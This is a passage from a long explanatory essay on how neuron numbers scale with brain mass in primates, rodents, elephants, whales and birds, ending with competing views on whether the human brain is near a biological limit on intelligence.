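Either way, the counts don't suggest that humans have more neurons than expected for a primate with a brain that size. If anything, the human cortex has fewer. On this view, the human brain is unusual in being the largest of any primate.

Herculano-Houzel applies similar reasoning to the ratio of brain size to body size. Humans look exceptional beside gorillas and orangutans, which have bodies as heavy as ours or heavier but brains about a third the size. But when the expected brain size for our bodies is based on the monkeys and smaller primates in her sample, the human brain is within 10% of it. She suggests that the great apes are the exceptions, with bodies much larger than expected for their brains. Her argument depends heavily on which species are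 compared, a weakness she also points out in the encephalization quotient.

### A rodent with as many neurons as a human

The most quoted consequence of the rodent rule is that a rodent with 86 billion neurons would need a brain of about 35 kilograms. The largest known brains, those of the biggest whales, weigh 9 or 10. Anyone can reproduce the estimate from the capybara, which has the largest brain in the rodent sample. A human has about 54 times as many neurons, so

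mass = 75 grams × 54^b

With b = 1.55, this gives about 36 kilograms. The result depends strongly on the exponent because the calculation extrapolates far beyond the largest rodent.

| Exponent | Rodent brain with 86 billion neurons |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 4 kg |
| 1.30 | 13 kg |
| 1.45 | 24 kg |
| 1.55 | 36 kg |
| 1.65 | 54 kg |

An error of 0.1 in the exponent changes the estimate by about half. Six species are too few to determine the exponent very precisely, so the rodent data support little more precision than "tens of kilograms." The first row assumes that density stops falling at the capybara's level. The brain would still weigh 4 kilograms, because a capybara's neurons are already much less densely packed than a human's.

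The estimate falls much further when it is based on mammals in general rather than rodents. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* gives an equation for non-primate mammals, with an exponent of 1.291 for the whole brain. For 86 billion neurons, the equation gives a brain of about 6 kilograms, no heavier than a killer whale's.

The primate advantage is not mostly an artefact of using rodents for comparison. A brain can reach a high total with little added mass by adding tiny neurons to the cerebellum, as the largest non-primate brains do. For the cortex alone, the same paper gives an exponent of 1.576, and its equation predicts that a non-primate cortex with the human number of neurons, 16.3 billion, would weigh about 19 kilograms, compared with 1.2 kilograms for the human cortex. The 19-kilogram figure is an extrapolation, since no non-primate in the data has close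 to 16 billion cortical neurons, but it is a better guide to what primates gained than the 35-kilogram figure.

Some non-primates also break the common rule. According to the minke whale paper, raccoons have about twice as many cortical neurons as expected, and the one brown bear in the data has only a quarter of the expected number. Both departures are much smaller than the roughly 16-fold difference between 19 kilograms and 1.2 kilograms.

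### How straight the primate line is

Whole-brain mass in primates no longer appears to scale linearly with neuron number, which would require an exponent of 1. The minke whale paper gives a primate exponent of 1.130 (standard error 0.036) in a fit that includes humans, which is more than three standard errors above 1. With this exponent, a brain with ten times the neurons has 13.5 times the mass, and its neuron density is about a quarter lower.

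The exponent for the primate cortex is 1.087, with a standard error of 0.074. This is compatible with 1, but also with 1.2, at which density would fall by more than a third for every tenfold gain in neurons. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues also fitted density directly and found a small but statistically significant decline, with an exponent of −0.150. That means a loss of 29% for every tenfold increase, compared with about 80% in other mammals. (If both fits used exactly the same figures, the density exponent would be 1 − 1.087, or −0.087, so the primate data behind them must differ slightly.)

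Primate species differ much more than these averages suggest. The cortex, including its white matter, has about 42 million neurons per gram in the owl monkey, 24 million in the rhesus monkey and 13 million in humans. White matter takes up a larger share of larger brains, but that can't explain all of the drop. For grey matter alone, Herculano-Houzel gives a range of 30 to 80 million neurons per gram in the primates her group had studied, while estimates for humans are between about 21 and 26 million. The human cortex therefore has a fairly low neuron density for a primate, although its density is extremely high for a mammalian cortex of its size.

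The whole brain can also have an exponent near 1 when one of its parts does not. In the insectivores, a group that includes moles and shrews, the whole-brain exponent is 1.016, which is closer to 1 than the primate figure, but the cortex has an exponent of 1.520, much like that of other non-primates. The whole brain scales almost linearly because the cerebellum, which has most of the neurons, has an exponent of 1.028. In primates, both the cortex and the cerebellum are close to linear. The rest of the primate brain may not be, since Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found, with more species, that a single exponent of 1.4 fitted it in primates and most other groups.

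Another weakness is the small number of species. The 2014 comparison used 15 primates, and *All brains are made of this* used 12. These species are not fully independent evidence, because closely related monkeys inherited much of their brain structure from a recent common ancestor. Evolutionary biologists usually correct for this. Herculano-Houzel chose not to, because she wanted to describe how brain mass varies with neuron number, whatever the evolutionary history behind it. Omitting the correction is reasonable for a description, but it probably makes the exponents look more certain than they are.

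Ancestry alone is unlikely to explain the contrast between primates and other mammals. *Evolutionary Pathways in Brain Morphology, Development, and Behavior in the Primate Lineage* summarises an analysis by Sansalone and colleagues of 201 species of mammals, birds and reptiles. After accounting for how the species are related, they found that neuron number rose more steeply with body size in primates than in any other group. This supports the idea that primates are distinctive, but it doesn't test whether neuron density is constant, because the analysis compared neuron number with body size.

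The great apes should be the best test, since their brains are between those of monkeys and humans in size, but the usual neuron counts for their cortex are partly inferred. Herculano-Houzel and Kaas counted cells in the cerebellum of orangutans and one gorilla, then used those counts to predict the mass of the cerebellum and the cortex. The predictions matched the real masses, so they concluded that apes follow the primate scaling rules. This implies about 9 billion cortical neurons in the gorilla and 8 billion in the orangutan.

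The inference is plausible, because most mammals have about four neurons in the cerebellum for every one in the cortex, and humans fit that ratio closely. But it depends on apes following the usual pattern, so it isn't independent evidence that they do. The table of cortical counts in the 2025 minke whale paper still has only predicted values for the gorilla and the orangutan. It gives 6 to 7 billion neurons for the chimpanzee, citing Miller and colleagues, whose comparison of methods covered only the primary visual cortex. After humans, the primate in the table with the largest firm count is the baboon, with 2.9 billion cortical neurons. The upper part of the line therefore depends mainly on humans.

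The primate data establish that a mammalian cortex can grow from monkey size to human size with only a modest loss of neuron density. No density limit forced neurons to become several times larger along the way, as happened in other mammals. The prediction for humans based on macaques was also accurate enough that an abrupt change just above human size would be surprising.

The line also predicts that a much larger primate brain, with 500 billion neurons, would weigh about 9 kilograms at human density, or about 11 kilograms with the exponent of 1.130. But it can't show that such a brain would work, because it describes only the mass of brains that exist, all of which belonged to animals that could feed them and respond quickly enough to survive.

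### The elephant

In 2009, before anyone had counted an elephant's neurons with the isotropic fractionator, Herculano-Houzel used the rodent and primate rules to predict how many neurons a 4,200-gram elephant brain would have. She guessed that the real number would be closer to the rodent prediction and might be far lower than in a human brain. The table compares her predictions with the count she and her colleagues later made in an adult male's brain, which weighed about 4,600 grams.

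| | Rodent rule | Primate rule | Actual count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 23 billion | 241 billion | 257 billion |
| Cortex | 3 billion | 62 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Cerebellum | 21 billion | 159 billion | 251 billion |

Her guess was right for the cortex but badly wrong for the whole brain. The elephant's cortex has less than a tenth of the neurons that the primate rule predicts, and its cerebellum has far more than either rule predicts. These differences happen to offset each other, so the total almost exactly matches the primate rule's prediction.

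The elephant's cortex fits the rule for its smaller African relatives, so it seems to be an ordinary but very large non-primate cortex. Its grey matter has about 3,700 neurons per milligram, roughly a sixth as many as in humans, which suggests that its neurons are about six times as large on average. About 10,800 neurons lie beneath each square millimetre of its cortical surface, compared with 80,000 in humans.

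The elephant's cerebellum is the anomaly. It has 45 neurons for every one in the cortex, about ten times the usual ratio, and they are more tightly packed than the scaling rule for the elephant's relatives predicts. The researchers suggest that the extra neurons help to control the trunk or to process the very low-pitched sounds elephants use to communicate. The elephant shows that a species can depart from its group's scaling rule in one part of the brain while following it in another, which suggests that the non-primate rule is a strong tendency rather than a fixed law.

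### The dispute over whales

Researchers disagree about how many neurons whales have. Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, used stereology on the brains of ten long-finned pilot whales from a hunt in the Faroe Islands. The neocortex, the six-layered sheet that makes up most of the cortex in humans, had an average of 37.2 billion neurons. That is almost twice the human figure by the same method and more than anyone had reported in any other mammal.

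Two weeks earlier, in the same journal, Kazu and colleagues had predicted a far lower number. They rearranged the rule for hoofed mammals, rodents and the elephant's relatives so that it gives neurons from mass:

cortical neurons = e^17.327 × (mass of cortex in grams)^0.590

Whales descend from hoofed mammals, so the scaling rule for hoofed mammals is a reasonable starting point. Under that rule, doubling the mass of the cortex adds only about 50% more neurons. For the closely related short-finned pilot whale, whose cortex weighs about 2,045 grams, the rule gives 3 billion neurons. The count and this prediction differ by a factor of twelve.

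In 2007, Eriksen and Pakkenberg used stereology to estimate that the minke whale has 12.8 billion neocortical neurons. In the 2025 paper, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues used the isotropic fractionator on the right half of one minke whale's brain. They cut the cortex into 148 blocks and counted the neurons in every block. Doubling the result gave 3.2 billion cortical neurons, a quarter of the earlier estimate. For a cortex of that mass, the non-primate rule predicts 3.4 billion neurons and the primate rule predicts 35.9 billion.

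Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues attribute the high figure to undersampling. The 2007 study examined 12 or 13 of more than 3,000 sections and counted at most 215 neurons per brain. The pilot whale study also counted few neurons, an average of 198 per animal.

Undersampling is a weak explanation for an error this large. A random count of 200 cells is typically off by about 7%, and small samples scatter estimates in both directions, yet the estimates for the ten pilot whales ranged from 29 to 46 billion, all far above 3 billion. In the new minke whale data, even the densest block of grey matter had only 4,510 neurons per milligram. The older figure of 12.8 billion neurons would require an average of about 11,300, so although sampling from dense regions could add to the error, no choice of sampling sites in that brain could have produced that figure. The two laboratories must differ in something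 more systematic, such as how they recognise a neuron or measure volume, or one of the methods works badly on whale tissue.

If the fractionator count is wrong, the most obvious explanation is that the NeuN antibody missed most of the cortical neurons. The antibody is unlikely to have failed generally, because it labelled about 71% of the cells in the same whale's cerebellum and gave a normal density of neurons there, but it could still have failed in the cortex alone.

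Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues also argue that the two methods agree on non-neuronal cells, which would mean that the fractionator was not losing nuclei. They found 133.5 billion of these cells in the cortex and estimate that a third of them line blood vessels. The remaining 89 billion or so are close to the 98.2 billion glia in the 2007 stereological study. But the 133.5 billion includes cells in the white matter. Mortensen and colleagues counted only down to the edge of the white matter, and if the 2007 study, from the same research group, did the same, its count should be compared with the grey matter alone. The grey matter has 47.5 billion non-neuronal cells, less than half the stereological number of glia. In that case, the methods disagree about both neurons and non-neuronal cells, and the comparison doesn't show that the fractionator kept all the nuclei.

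Other microscope studies have not resolved the disagreement. *Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums* estimates neuron totals for several whales and dolphins by multiplying the cortex's thickness, surface area and average neuron density. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues object that its average densities are too high because they give each layer equal weight, although the outermost layer is thick in whales and has few neurons. An older count in fin whales found 6,500 to 7,000 neurons per milligram. That density would give the minke whale's grey matter 7 or 8 billion neurons, which is between the two disputed figures.

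On balance, the lower figure for the minke whale is more credible. The researchers counted every block of the hemisphere, and the result matched a prediction based on the whale's land-living relatives. However, the count comes from only one animal, and the laboratory that produced it also developed the method and the scaling rule. The pilot whale's neuron count is less settled, because the low figure is only a prediction, and large-brained species can depart from such predictions, as the elephant's cerebellum does.

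If whales have 3 to 5 billion cortical neurons, humans have the most of any mammal counted so far, at about 16 billion, and we don't know whether a mammalian cortex can exceed that. If pilot whales really have 37 billion, a mammal has already far exceeded the human number, whatever those neurons do. A direct test may be possible, because Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues preserved the left half of the minke whale's brain for microscopy. A stereologist could count the neurons in that half and compare the result with the fractionator's count for the right half.

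## Neuron numbers in crows, parrots and other birds

The dispute over whales is about how many neurons a very large cortex contains, but birds are relevant to a different limit, the density of neurons. Kabadayi and colleagues suggested in their 2016 paper on impulse control that neuron numbers might explain why corvids, the crow family, did as well as apes with far larger brains. They could not test the idea because the first survey of neuron numbers in birds was not published until later that year.

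### The first survey

In *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (2016), Seweryn Olkowicz, Pavel Němec, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues used the isotropic fractionator to count neurons in the brains of 28 bird species. The birds ranged from the zebra finch to the emu, according to Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to the term ‘bird brain’* (2016). Scientific American's *Bird Brains Have as Many Neurons as Some Primates* reports that the method can process a whole bird brain in a day.

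Counting neurons in birds takes an extra precaution because their red blood cells, unlike those of mammals, have nuclei. Ströckens, Neves and colleagues (2022), in *High associative neuron numbers could drive cognitive performance in corvid species*, describe how they kept blood cells out of their counts. The blood cells' nuclei are long and oval, and they glow under the microscope even without a label.

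Olkowicz and colleagues found that parrots and songbirds (a group that includes crows) have, on average, about double the neurons of a primate whose brain weighs the same. Their advantage over rodents with equally heavy brains is between twofold and fourfold. Herculano-Houzel told Scientific American that the team had expected birds to differ from mammals but had no idea a parrot would have as many neurons as a mid-sized primate.

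A raven's brain weighs roughly 15 grams, about as much as an owl monkey's or an agouti's, but it has 2.2 billion neurons, about 1.5 times as many as the owl monkey's and more than 2.5 times as many as the agouti's. The differences are larger in the pallium, the part of the brain that matters most here. The raven has 1.2 billion neurons there, 2.7 times as many as the owl monkey has in its cortex and more than ten times as many as the agouti has in its cortex.

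Errors of 20% in opposite directions could be just enough to explain why the raven's neuron count is higher than the owl monkey's for the whole brain, but not for the pallium. The general finding is also more reliable than a comparison of any two species, because it averages many birds.

| | Neurons, whole brain | Neurons, pallium or cortex | Share in pallium or cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra finch | 0.13 billion | 0.06 billion | 42% |
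| Raven | 2.17 billion | 1.20 billion | 55% |
| Kea (a New Zealand parrot) | 2.15 billion | 1.28 billion | 60% |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 3.14 billion | 1.92 billion | 61% |
| Capuchin monkey | 3.69 billion | 1.14 billion | 31% |
| Rhesus monkey | 6.38 billion | 1.71 billion | 27% |

The raven and the kea have about as many pallial neurons as the capuchin has cortical ones, and the macaw has about as many as the rhesus macaque. The birds have 5 to 12% more, a difference too small to mean much. The monkeys' brains are much larger. A capuchin's brain weighs 52 grams, more than three times as much as a raven's, and Vanderbilt University compares the macaw's brain to an unshelled walnut and the macaque's to a lemon.

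The raven has about 145 million neurons per gram of whole brain, and the capuchin about 71 million. The constant a in M = aN^b describes this sort of difference. The exponent b, however, is similar in the two groups. Ströckens and colleagues summarise earlier work that found b to be close to 1 for the pallium in songbirds and parrots, as it is for the cortex in primates. In both groups, then, average neuron size changes little as the number of neurons in the pallium or cortex increases.

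### Fewer neurons in the cerebellum

Density only partly explains how the birds match the monkeys in pallial neurons. The table also shows that the monkeys have more neurons in the whole brain, but the birds have a much larger share of theirs in the pallium. That share seems to grow with brain size, from 42% in the tiny zebra finch to 55% in the raven.

Most of a mammal's remaining neurons are in the cerebellum. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* uses the 2016 counts to compare the pallium with the cerebellum. For every neuron in the cerebellum, parrots have 1.6 in the pallium, songbirds 0.98, other birds 0.7 and mammals 0.26.

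A macaw has 1.9 billion neurons in its pallium and only 1.2 billion in the rest of its brain. At the mammalian ratio of cerebellar to cortical neurons, its cerebellum alone would have 7.4 billion. Herculano-Houzel's view that cognitive ability depends on the cortex assumes that the cerebellum has enough neurons to work with it. Judging by birds, a much lower ratio than mammals have may be enough, unless the cerebellum has a smaller part in what the bird pallium does.

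### Large bird brains with few neurons

Not all birds have a high density of neurons. The emu can stand six feet tall but has 439 million pallial neurons, fewer than the jackdaw, which has 492 million. The starling has 226 million, about twice as many as the wild turkey (106 million) or the Victoria crowned pigeon (118 million), which is one of the largest pigeons.

Ströckens and colleagues counted neurons in four animals from each of six species: pigeon, chicken, ostrich, hooded crow, carrion crow and rook. They chose the ostrich because it has the largest brain of any bird. They ground up one hemisphere per animal, so the figures below are double their averages. The primate figures are for the cortex with its white matter.

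| | Mass of pallium or cortex | Neurons | Neurons per gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigeon | 0.7 g | 80 million | 118 million |
| Chicken | 0.9 g | 124 million | 145 million |
| Hooded crow | 4.6 g | 604 million | 135 million |
| Carrion crow | 4.3 g | 672 million | 156 million |
| Rook | 4.2 g | 817 million | 197 million |
| Ostrich | 15.0 g | 416 million | 27 million |
| Owl monkey | 10.5 g | 442 million | 42 million |
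| Rhesus monkey | 70 g | 1.7 billion | 24 million |
| Human | 1,233 g | 16.3 billion | 13 million |

Crows stand out from chickens because their pallium is about five times as heavy, with no drop in neuron density. The ostrich shows the more usual pattern, in which density falls as the pallium gets larger. Its pallium has 17 times the mass of the chicken's but only 3.4 times the neurons, so between the two species, mass increases as neuron number raised to a power of about 2.4. That exponent is higher than in any group of mammals, but two distantly related species are not enough to establish a scaling rule.

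These counts also serve as a check on the fractionator in birds. Olkowicz's team counted 820 million pallial neurons in the rook, almost identical to the later study's figure of 817 million. Other counts of 72 million for the pigeon and 479 million for the ostrich are within about 15% of the figures in the table. The chicken is an exception. A separate count for its wild ancestor, the red junglefowl, is 61 million, half the figure for the chicken. The chickens came from a commercial breed, but it is not clear that breeding could double the number. All the studies could still share an error, because they used the same method and Herculano-Houzel worked on both the 2016 survey and the crow study.

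### Where a crow's extra neurons are

Ströckens and colleagues examined whether crows have more neurons throughout the pallium or mainly in its associative areas, which combine information from several senses instead of receiving it directly from one. They treated the mesopallium and nidopallium as associative. The mesopallium has no direct sensory input and sends no fibres out of the forebrain. The nidopallium is associative except for small sensory zones that make up about 7% of it, and it contains an area that many researchers consider the functional equivalent of the prefrontal cortex, which mammals use in planning and decision-making. The team compared these regions with the hyperpallium, which is mainly sensory, especially visual.

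| Neurons, millions | Pigeon | Chicken | Ostrich | Hooded crow | Carrion crow | Rook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mesopallium | 21 | 32 | 82 | 162 | 179 | 232 |
| Nidopallium | 42 | 59 | 166 | 314 | 365 | 428 |
| Hyperpallium | 9 | 17 | 122 | 101 | 97 | 126 |
| Rest of pallium | 9 | 15 | 47 | 27 | 30 | 31 |

All three crow species have at least about twice as many neurons as the ostrich in the mesopallium and nidopallium, which are associative areas, but not clearly more elsewhere. With four animals per species, not every difference is statistically significant. The hooded crow does not have significantly more neurons than the ostrich in the nidopallium, and only the rook has significantly more in the pallium as a whole.

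Compared with the pigeon, however, the carrion crow has about nine times as many neurons in each associative area and ten times as many in the hyperpallium. Associative areas hold 78% of the pigeon's pallial neurons, 79 to 81% of the crows' and only 60% of the ostrich's. So crows seem to have a scaled-up version of an ordinary bird pallium, and the ostrich seems to be the exception. The ostrich has the largest eyes of any land vertebrate, and Ströckens and colleagues suggest that it differs because an unusually large hyperpallium may help it to aim its pecks.

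The paper's hypothesis was about the absolute number of associative neurons, and crows have many more of these than the other three birds. Its comparison with primates is less convincing. The two associative areas in one hemisphere of a crow contain about 240 to 330 million neurons, while the prefrontal region in one hemisphere contains 68 million in a rhesus monkey, 115 million in a baboon and, the researchers predict, fewer than 300 million in a chimpanzee. But this compares nearly all of a crow's associative pallium with a region that has about 8% of a primate's cortical neurons. Primates also have large associative areas further back in the cortex, and counting those would favour the primates.

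Researchers also dispute the borders between the areas. Ströckens and colleagues drew them from visible landmarks and known connections. Another group divides the pallium according to which genes are active in each area, and would assign part of what is here called hyperpallium to the mesopallium. Their borders would change the totals for individual areas but not the total for the pallium as a whole.

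The subpallium, the part of the forebrain beneath the pallium, includes the striatum, which is involved in choosing between actions. Across the six species, the number of neurons in the subpallium correlates strongly with the numbers in the mesopallium and nidopallium (r² of 0.85 and 0.88) and less strongly with the number in the hyperpallium (0.49). The researchers take this as a sign that the associative areas and the striatum work together in birds, as they do in primates. Six species are few for a correlation, and big brains tend to have more neurons in every region, so the difference between the areas is more informative than the high values.

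### Four changes in 300 million years

The counts in birds and mammals do not show which group changed, or when. Reptiles can help settle this because they are the only other living descendants of the common ancestor of birds and mammals. Before 2022, researchers had neuron counts for only four reptile species.

Kristina Kverková, Němec and colleagues filled that gap in *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes*. They counted neurons in 107 species of lizards, snakes and turtles and 37 more species of birds, then added published counts to reach 251 species of amniotes (reptiles, birds and mammals).

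Birds have on average 21 times as many neurons as reptiles of the same body mass, and mammals have 20 times as many. The 3.9-kilogram Asian water monitor has 78 million neurons, more than any other lizard or snake in the sample, while a 168-gram golden hamster has 84 million. A 90-kilogram Nile crocodile has about half as many neurons as a goldcrest, a songbird that weighs 4.5 grams.

Larger brains only partly explain why birds and mammals have more neurons than reptiles. Birds' brains are about six times as heavy as those of reptiles of the same body mass, and mammals' about eight times, so both groups must also have packed their neurons more densely. Neuron numbers increased most in the cerebellum, where birds have 45 times and mammals 69 times the number expected for a reptile. In the telencephalon, which consists of the pallium and subpallium, birds have 17 times and mammals 9 times the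 expected number.

To find out when the scaling rules changed, Kverková and colleagues placed all the species on a dated evolutionary tree. They used a statistical model in which the slope or height of the scaling line could change on any branch. They compared many different sets of changes and kept those with a probability above 0.7 under the model, then tested each one with a regression that accounts for the species' relatedness.

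Kverková and colleagues found only four major changes. Two occurred on the branches leading to birds and to mammals, a third in the anthropoid primates (monkeys and apes), and a fourth in the core land birds, which in this sample were hawks and eagles, owls, falcons, parrots and songbirds. Their model showed no major change among the reptiles. They infer that strong constraints keep each group close to its own rule.

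The finding of only four changes depends partly on the procedure. The researchers reported a change only if it affected a group of more than three species, so an oddity such as the elephant's cerebellum would not appear, however large. They also expect that studying more species could reveal more changes. Still, the result fits the earlier counts well. Most groups have kept roughly the rule they inherited, and dense packing did not arise gradually in every clever lineage.

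Kverková and colleagues found that a single line relates neuron number to brain mass in both core land birds and anthropoid primates. This appears to conflict with the 2016 survey, in which Olkowicz's team reported that parrots and songbirds have twice as many neurons as primates of the same brain mass. The core land birds also include hawks, eagles and falcons, which may bring the average down. Kverková's team also merged groups when the difference between them was not statistically significant, and with only 11 primates in the sample, a fairly large difference could go undetected. Comparing the raven with the owl monkey suggests that there is a real difference, at least for some birds.

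In the core land birds, the extra neurons are in the telencephalon, without a matching gain in the cerebellum, whereas in primates the two structures gained neurons together. The two groups may therefore have reached similar neuron totals in different ways.

Birds with large brains for their body size also tend to have high neuron densities for their brain size, so they gain neurons in two ways. Primates show the same link, but mammals in general do not. Relative brain size should therefore be a better guide to neuron number in birds than in mammals, where the encephalization quotient works poorly.

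Within each group, bigger animals still have more neurons. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, part of an exchange about how many neurons *Tyrannosaurus rex* had, calculates that body mass explains about 80% of the variation in forebrain neuron numbers among mammals and about 90% among primates. Its opponents had argued that neuron number does not follow body size in any simple way across amniotes. The two positions are compatible because the relationship differs between groups, and a crow has far more neurons than a lizard of equal weight.

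### Nuclei instead of layers

Neuroscientists long thought little of birds, partly because of the anatomy of their brains. About a century ago, the neurologist Ludwig Edinger thought that brains had evolved by adding new parts on top of old ones. Because the bird forebrain has no layered cortex, he took most of it for an enlarged striatum and gave its regions names such as "paleostriatum", meaning old striatum. Most of it is actually pallium. According to Scientific American, an international group of experts argued in 2005 that the old names were holding back research, and the field adopted new ones.

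Much of the bird pallium consists of clusters of neurons instead of layers, as *The chick pallium displays divergent expression patterns of chick orthologues* describes. Anatomists call these clusters nuclei, but they are different from the nuclei inside cells. The mesopallium, nidopallium and arcopallium form a large mass called the dorsal ventricular ridge. Its main connections are similar to those of the cortex. Some neurons in the arcopallium, for example, send axons to the brainstem and spinal cord, as neurons in the fifth layer of the mammalian motor cortex do.

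Tecumseh Fitch, one of Olkowicz's co-authors, thinks the clusters explain the density. In the University of Vienna's *Birds Pack More Neurons into Smaller Brains* (2016), he compares the cortex to a layer cake that can have only six layers, so adding neurons makes it wider. This moves neurons further apart and requires longer and thicker connections. He compares neurons in a bird's brain to raisins in a pudding, which evolution can add wherever they are useful. In the Vanderbilt University release, Herculano-Houzel proposes a different explanation, that birds keep most neurons small and locally connected and let only a small percentage grow large enough for long connections.

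The counts can't test either idea directly, because grinding the tissue destroys the connections. But the ostrich is a problem for Fitch's explanation if clusters alone are supposed to produce dense packing. Its pallium has the same general plan as a crow's, yet its neuron density is lower than that of an owl monkey's cortex and close to that of a rhesus monkey's. Clusters may make dense packing easier, but something else must determine whether a species has it. Herculano-Houzel's explanation is easier to reconcile with the ostrich, since the share of neurons with long connections could differ between species, though nobody has shown that it does.

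The contrast between layers and clusters is also less sharp than it once seemed. In 2020, Stacho and colleagues examined the bird pallium with three-dimensional polarised light imaging, which shows the direction of individual axons, and traced the connections between selected neurons. According to *Conscious birds*, they found that the sensory areas have layers and columns, with fibres running at right angles to each other and a small circuit that repeats throughout. *Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain* adds that long fibres run across the columns and link them to areas for memory, movement and decision-making. This organisation resembles that of the mammalian cortex.

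Only the sensory areas have this cortex-like arrangement. The associative areas, which contain about four fifths of a crow's pallial neurons, are organised differently. This makes it harder to argue that a bird's pallium is simply a more compact version of the mammalian cortex.

### Similar circuits with separate origins

Birds and mammals might have inherited their similar circuits from their common ancestor. Harvey Karten, who described the similarities in the 1960s, held this view. *Functional constraints in the evolution of brain circuits* summarises his "equivalent cell hypothesis", according to which cells in the nidopallium of birds and in parts of the mammalian cortex descend from the same ancestral circuit, even though they form clusters in birds and layers in mammals.

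Two papers published in *Science* in 2025 count against the simplest version of this idea. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues compared the development of sensory circuits in chicks, geckos and mice. They recorded when each neuron formed, measured which genes were active in individual cells and mapped where those cells were. Neurons at corresponding points in the circuits formed at different times and in different regions of the embryonic brain. If the circuits had a common origin, one would expect these neurons to form in the same region at about the same stage. The excitatory neurons, which activate the cells they connect to, also began to differ early in development. In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), Marco Grillo,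 one of the researchers, compares the circuits to the wings of birds and bats, which do the same job but develop in very different ways.

The other paper, *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, by Zaremba and colleagues, compares catalogues of cell types from chickens, mice and reptiles. The bird pallium shares most of its types of inhibitory neurons, which quieten other cells, with mice and reptiles. The excitatory neuron types in and around the hippocampus, a region important for memory, are similar across the three groups, but those in the rest of the pallium have diverged.

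Birds and mammals therefore seem to have started with much the same basic materials and evolved their sensory circuits separately. Both studies used chickens, and neither explains why some birds have such small neurons. But their findings weaken the case for generalising from birds to mammals. If a crow's pallium and a monkey's cortex had the same cells in a different arrangement, the crow's neuron density would be good evidence of how densely a mammal's neurons could be packed. Many of the excitatory cells differ, however, so mammalian cortical neurons might not be able to shrink as far and still work.

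### How dense the tissue can be

The rook's pallium has about 15 times as many neurons per gram as the human cortex, or seven to eight times as many if human white matter is excluded. It has about 2.5 times as many neurons per gram as the densest primate grey matter that Herculano-Houzel's group had found, even though the rook's figure includes all the fibres running through the pallium.

This shows that the primate cortex has not reached the highest neuron density possible for vertebrate brain tissue that does the work of a cortex. Corvids and parrots can solve difficult problems, which suggests that their dense tissue works well. The comparison has to be limited to tissue that does this kind of work, because mammals have equally dense tissue elsewhere. For example, neurons are packed slightly more densely in the elephant's cerebellum, which has tiny granule cells, than in the rook's pallium.

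The evidence comes entirely from small brains. A rook's pallium weighs about 4 grams and a human cortex 1,233 grams, some 300 times as much. The ostrich has the heaviest brain of any bird, but its 15-gram pallium already has a neuron density close to that of a rhesus monkey's cortex, so it does not extend the evidence toward human size.

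## Three views of what the counts say about a limit on intelligence

Rooks pack neurons far more densely than humans do, but researchers disagree about what this implies for a brain of human size. On the headroom view, the counts leave a lot of room for better brains. On the near-limit view, mammalian brains have little left to gain, because every improvement in the number, speed or density of neurons makes something else worse. On the circuits view, neuron counts cannot settle the question, because what neurons achieve depends on how they connect and on learning.

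### The headroom view

The blogger Scott Alexander popularised this reading of the counts in Slate Star Codex's *Neurons And Intelligence* (2019). He argued that ranking animals, whether primates or birds, by their number of cortical neurons matches most people's impressions of which ones are clever. He put human density at about 25,000 neurons per milligram and the highest bird densities at 200,000. These figures agree with the counts for human grey matter and the rook's pallium. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has advised the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave a fuller account of why brains stopped growing on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* (2023).

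Both men are mainly interested in AI, and neither sets out an argument about the ceiling for biological brains. But their claims combine into a strong one:

1. The number of neurons in the cortex, or in a bird's pallium, largely determines how intelligent a species can be.
2. Primates went from monkey-sized to human-sized brains with only a modest loss of neuron density, and nothing in the data suggests that their scaling rule is about to fail.
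3. Crows and parrots solve hard problems with tissue several times denser than a primate's cortex, and no mammal has a cortex like that.
4. Brains stop growing when a slightly larger one no longer helps an animal to leave more descendants, which can happen long before they reach a physical limit.

Therefore the human brain is probably well short of the most intelligent brain that neurons could form.

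At the rook's neuron density, the human cortex would hold about 240 billion neurons instead of 16 billion. Converting only a tenth of the cortex would bring the total to 39 billion. Both estimates assume that such dense tissue would work as well in a human skull as it does in a rook's, which nobody has shown.

Alexander's evidence that neuron number matters included a survey from *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019) by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. In the survey, 83 people read anonymised descriptions of how two bird species and two primate species behave in the wild. They generally judged the bird and the primate with more neurons to be more intelligent, largely because those species use tools. Hiding the animals' names was a sensible precaution, but four species are far too few to establish a general rule.

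Alexander also pointed out the most awkward case for his own view, the pilot whale, whose reported 37 billion cortical neurons now look doubtful.

Shulman relies more on the primate scaling rule. He told Patel that a "brute force story" explains much of what is different about humans: they have a brain more than three times as large as a chimpanzee's and a longer childhood in which to train it. But a neuron count doesn't measure changes in wiring, so humans falling near the primate line doesn't show that the number of neurons alone made them clever.

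Shulman was more cautious in an earlier written discussion with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (Shulman and Yudkowsky). He suggested that birds and primates had improved their "hardware" rather than their "software", but added that the evidence was not conclusive and that brain volume accounts for only a minority of the genetic influences on human cognitive ability.

Shulman's main contribution is the claim that evolution stopped early. A long childhood is no use to an animal that dies young. If a small mammal has a 50% chance of dying in every three months, only one in 1,024 will live through a childhood of 30 months. Bigger animals live longer but may have less use for intelligence. Whales, for example, have no hands, so they would gain little from thinking of a tool. Humans had hands, language and companions to learn from, so a larger brain continued to give them a net advantage.

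Shulman also estimates what another doubling of the human brain would bring. It would raise the brain's share of the body's energy from about 20% to 40%. Among living people, brain size and cognitive ability have a correlation of roughly 0.25, and he counts a doubling as about eight standard deviations of brain size. The expected gain in cognitive ability is then

8 × 0.25 = 2 standard deviations

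or 30 IQ points. He thinks that for most of history this would not clearly have repaid the cost, because a person with a hungrier brain was more likely to die in a famine and had less energy for fighting infections.

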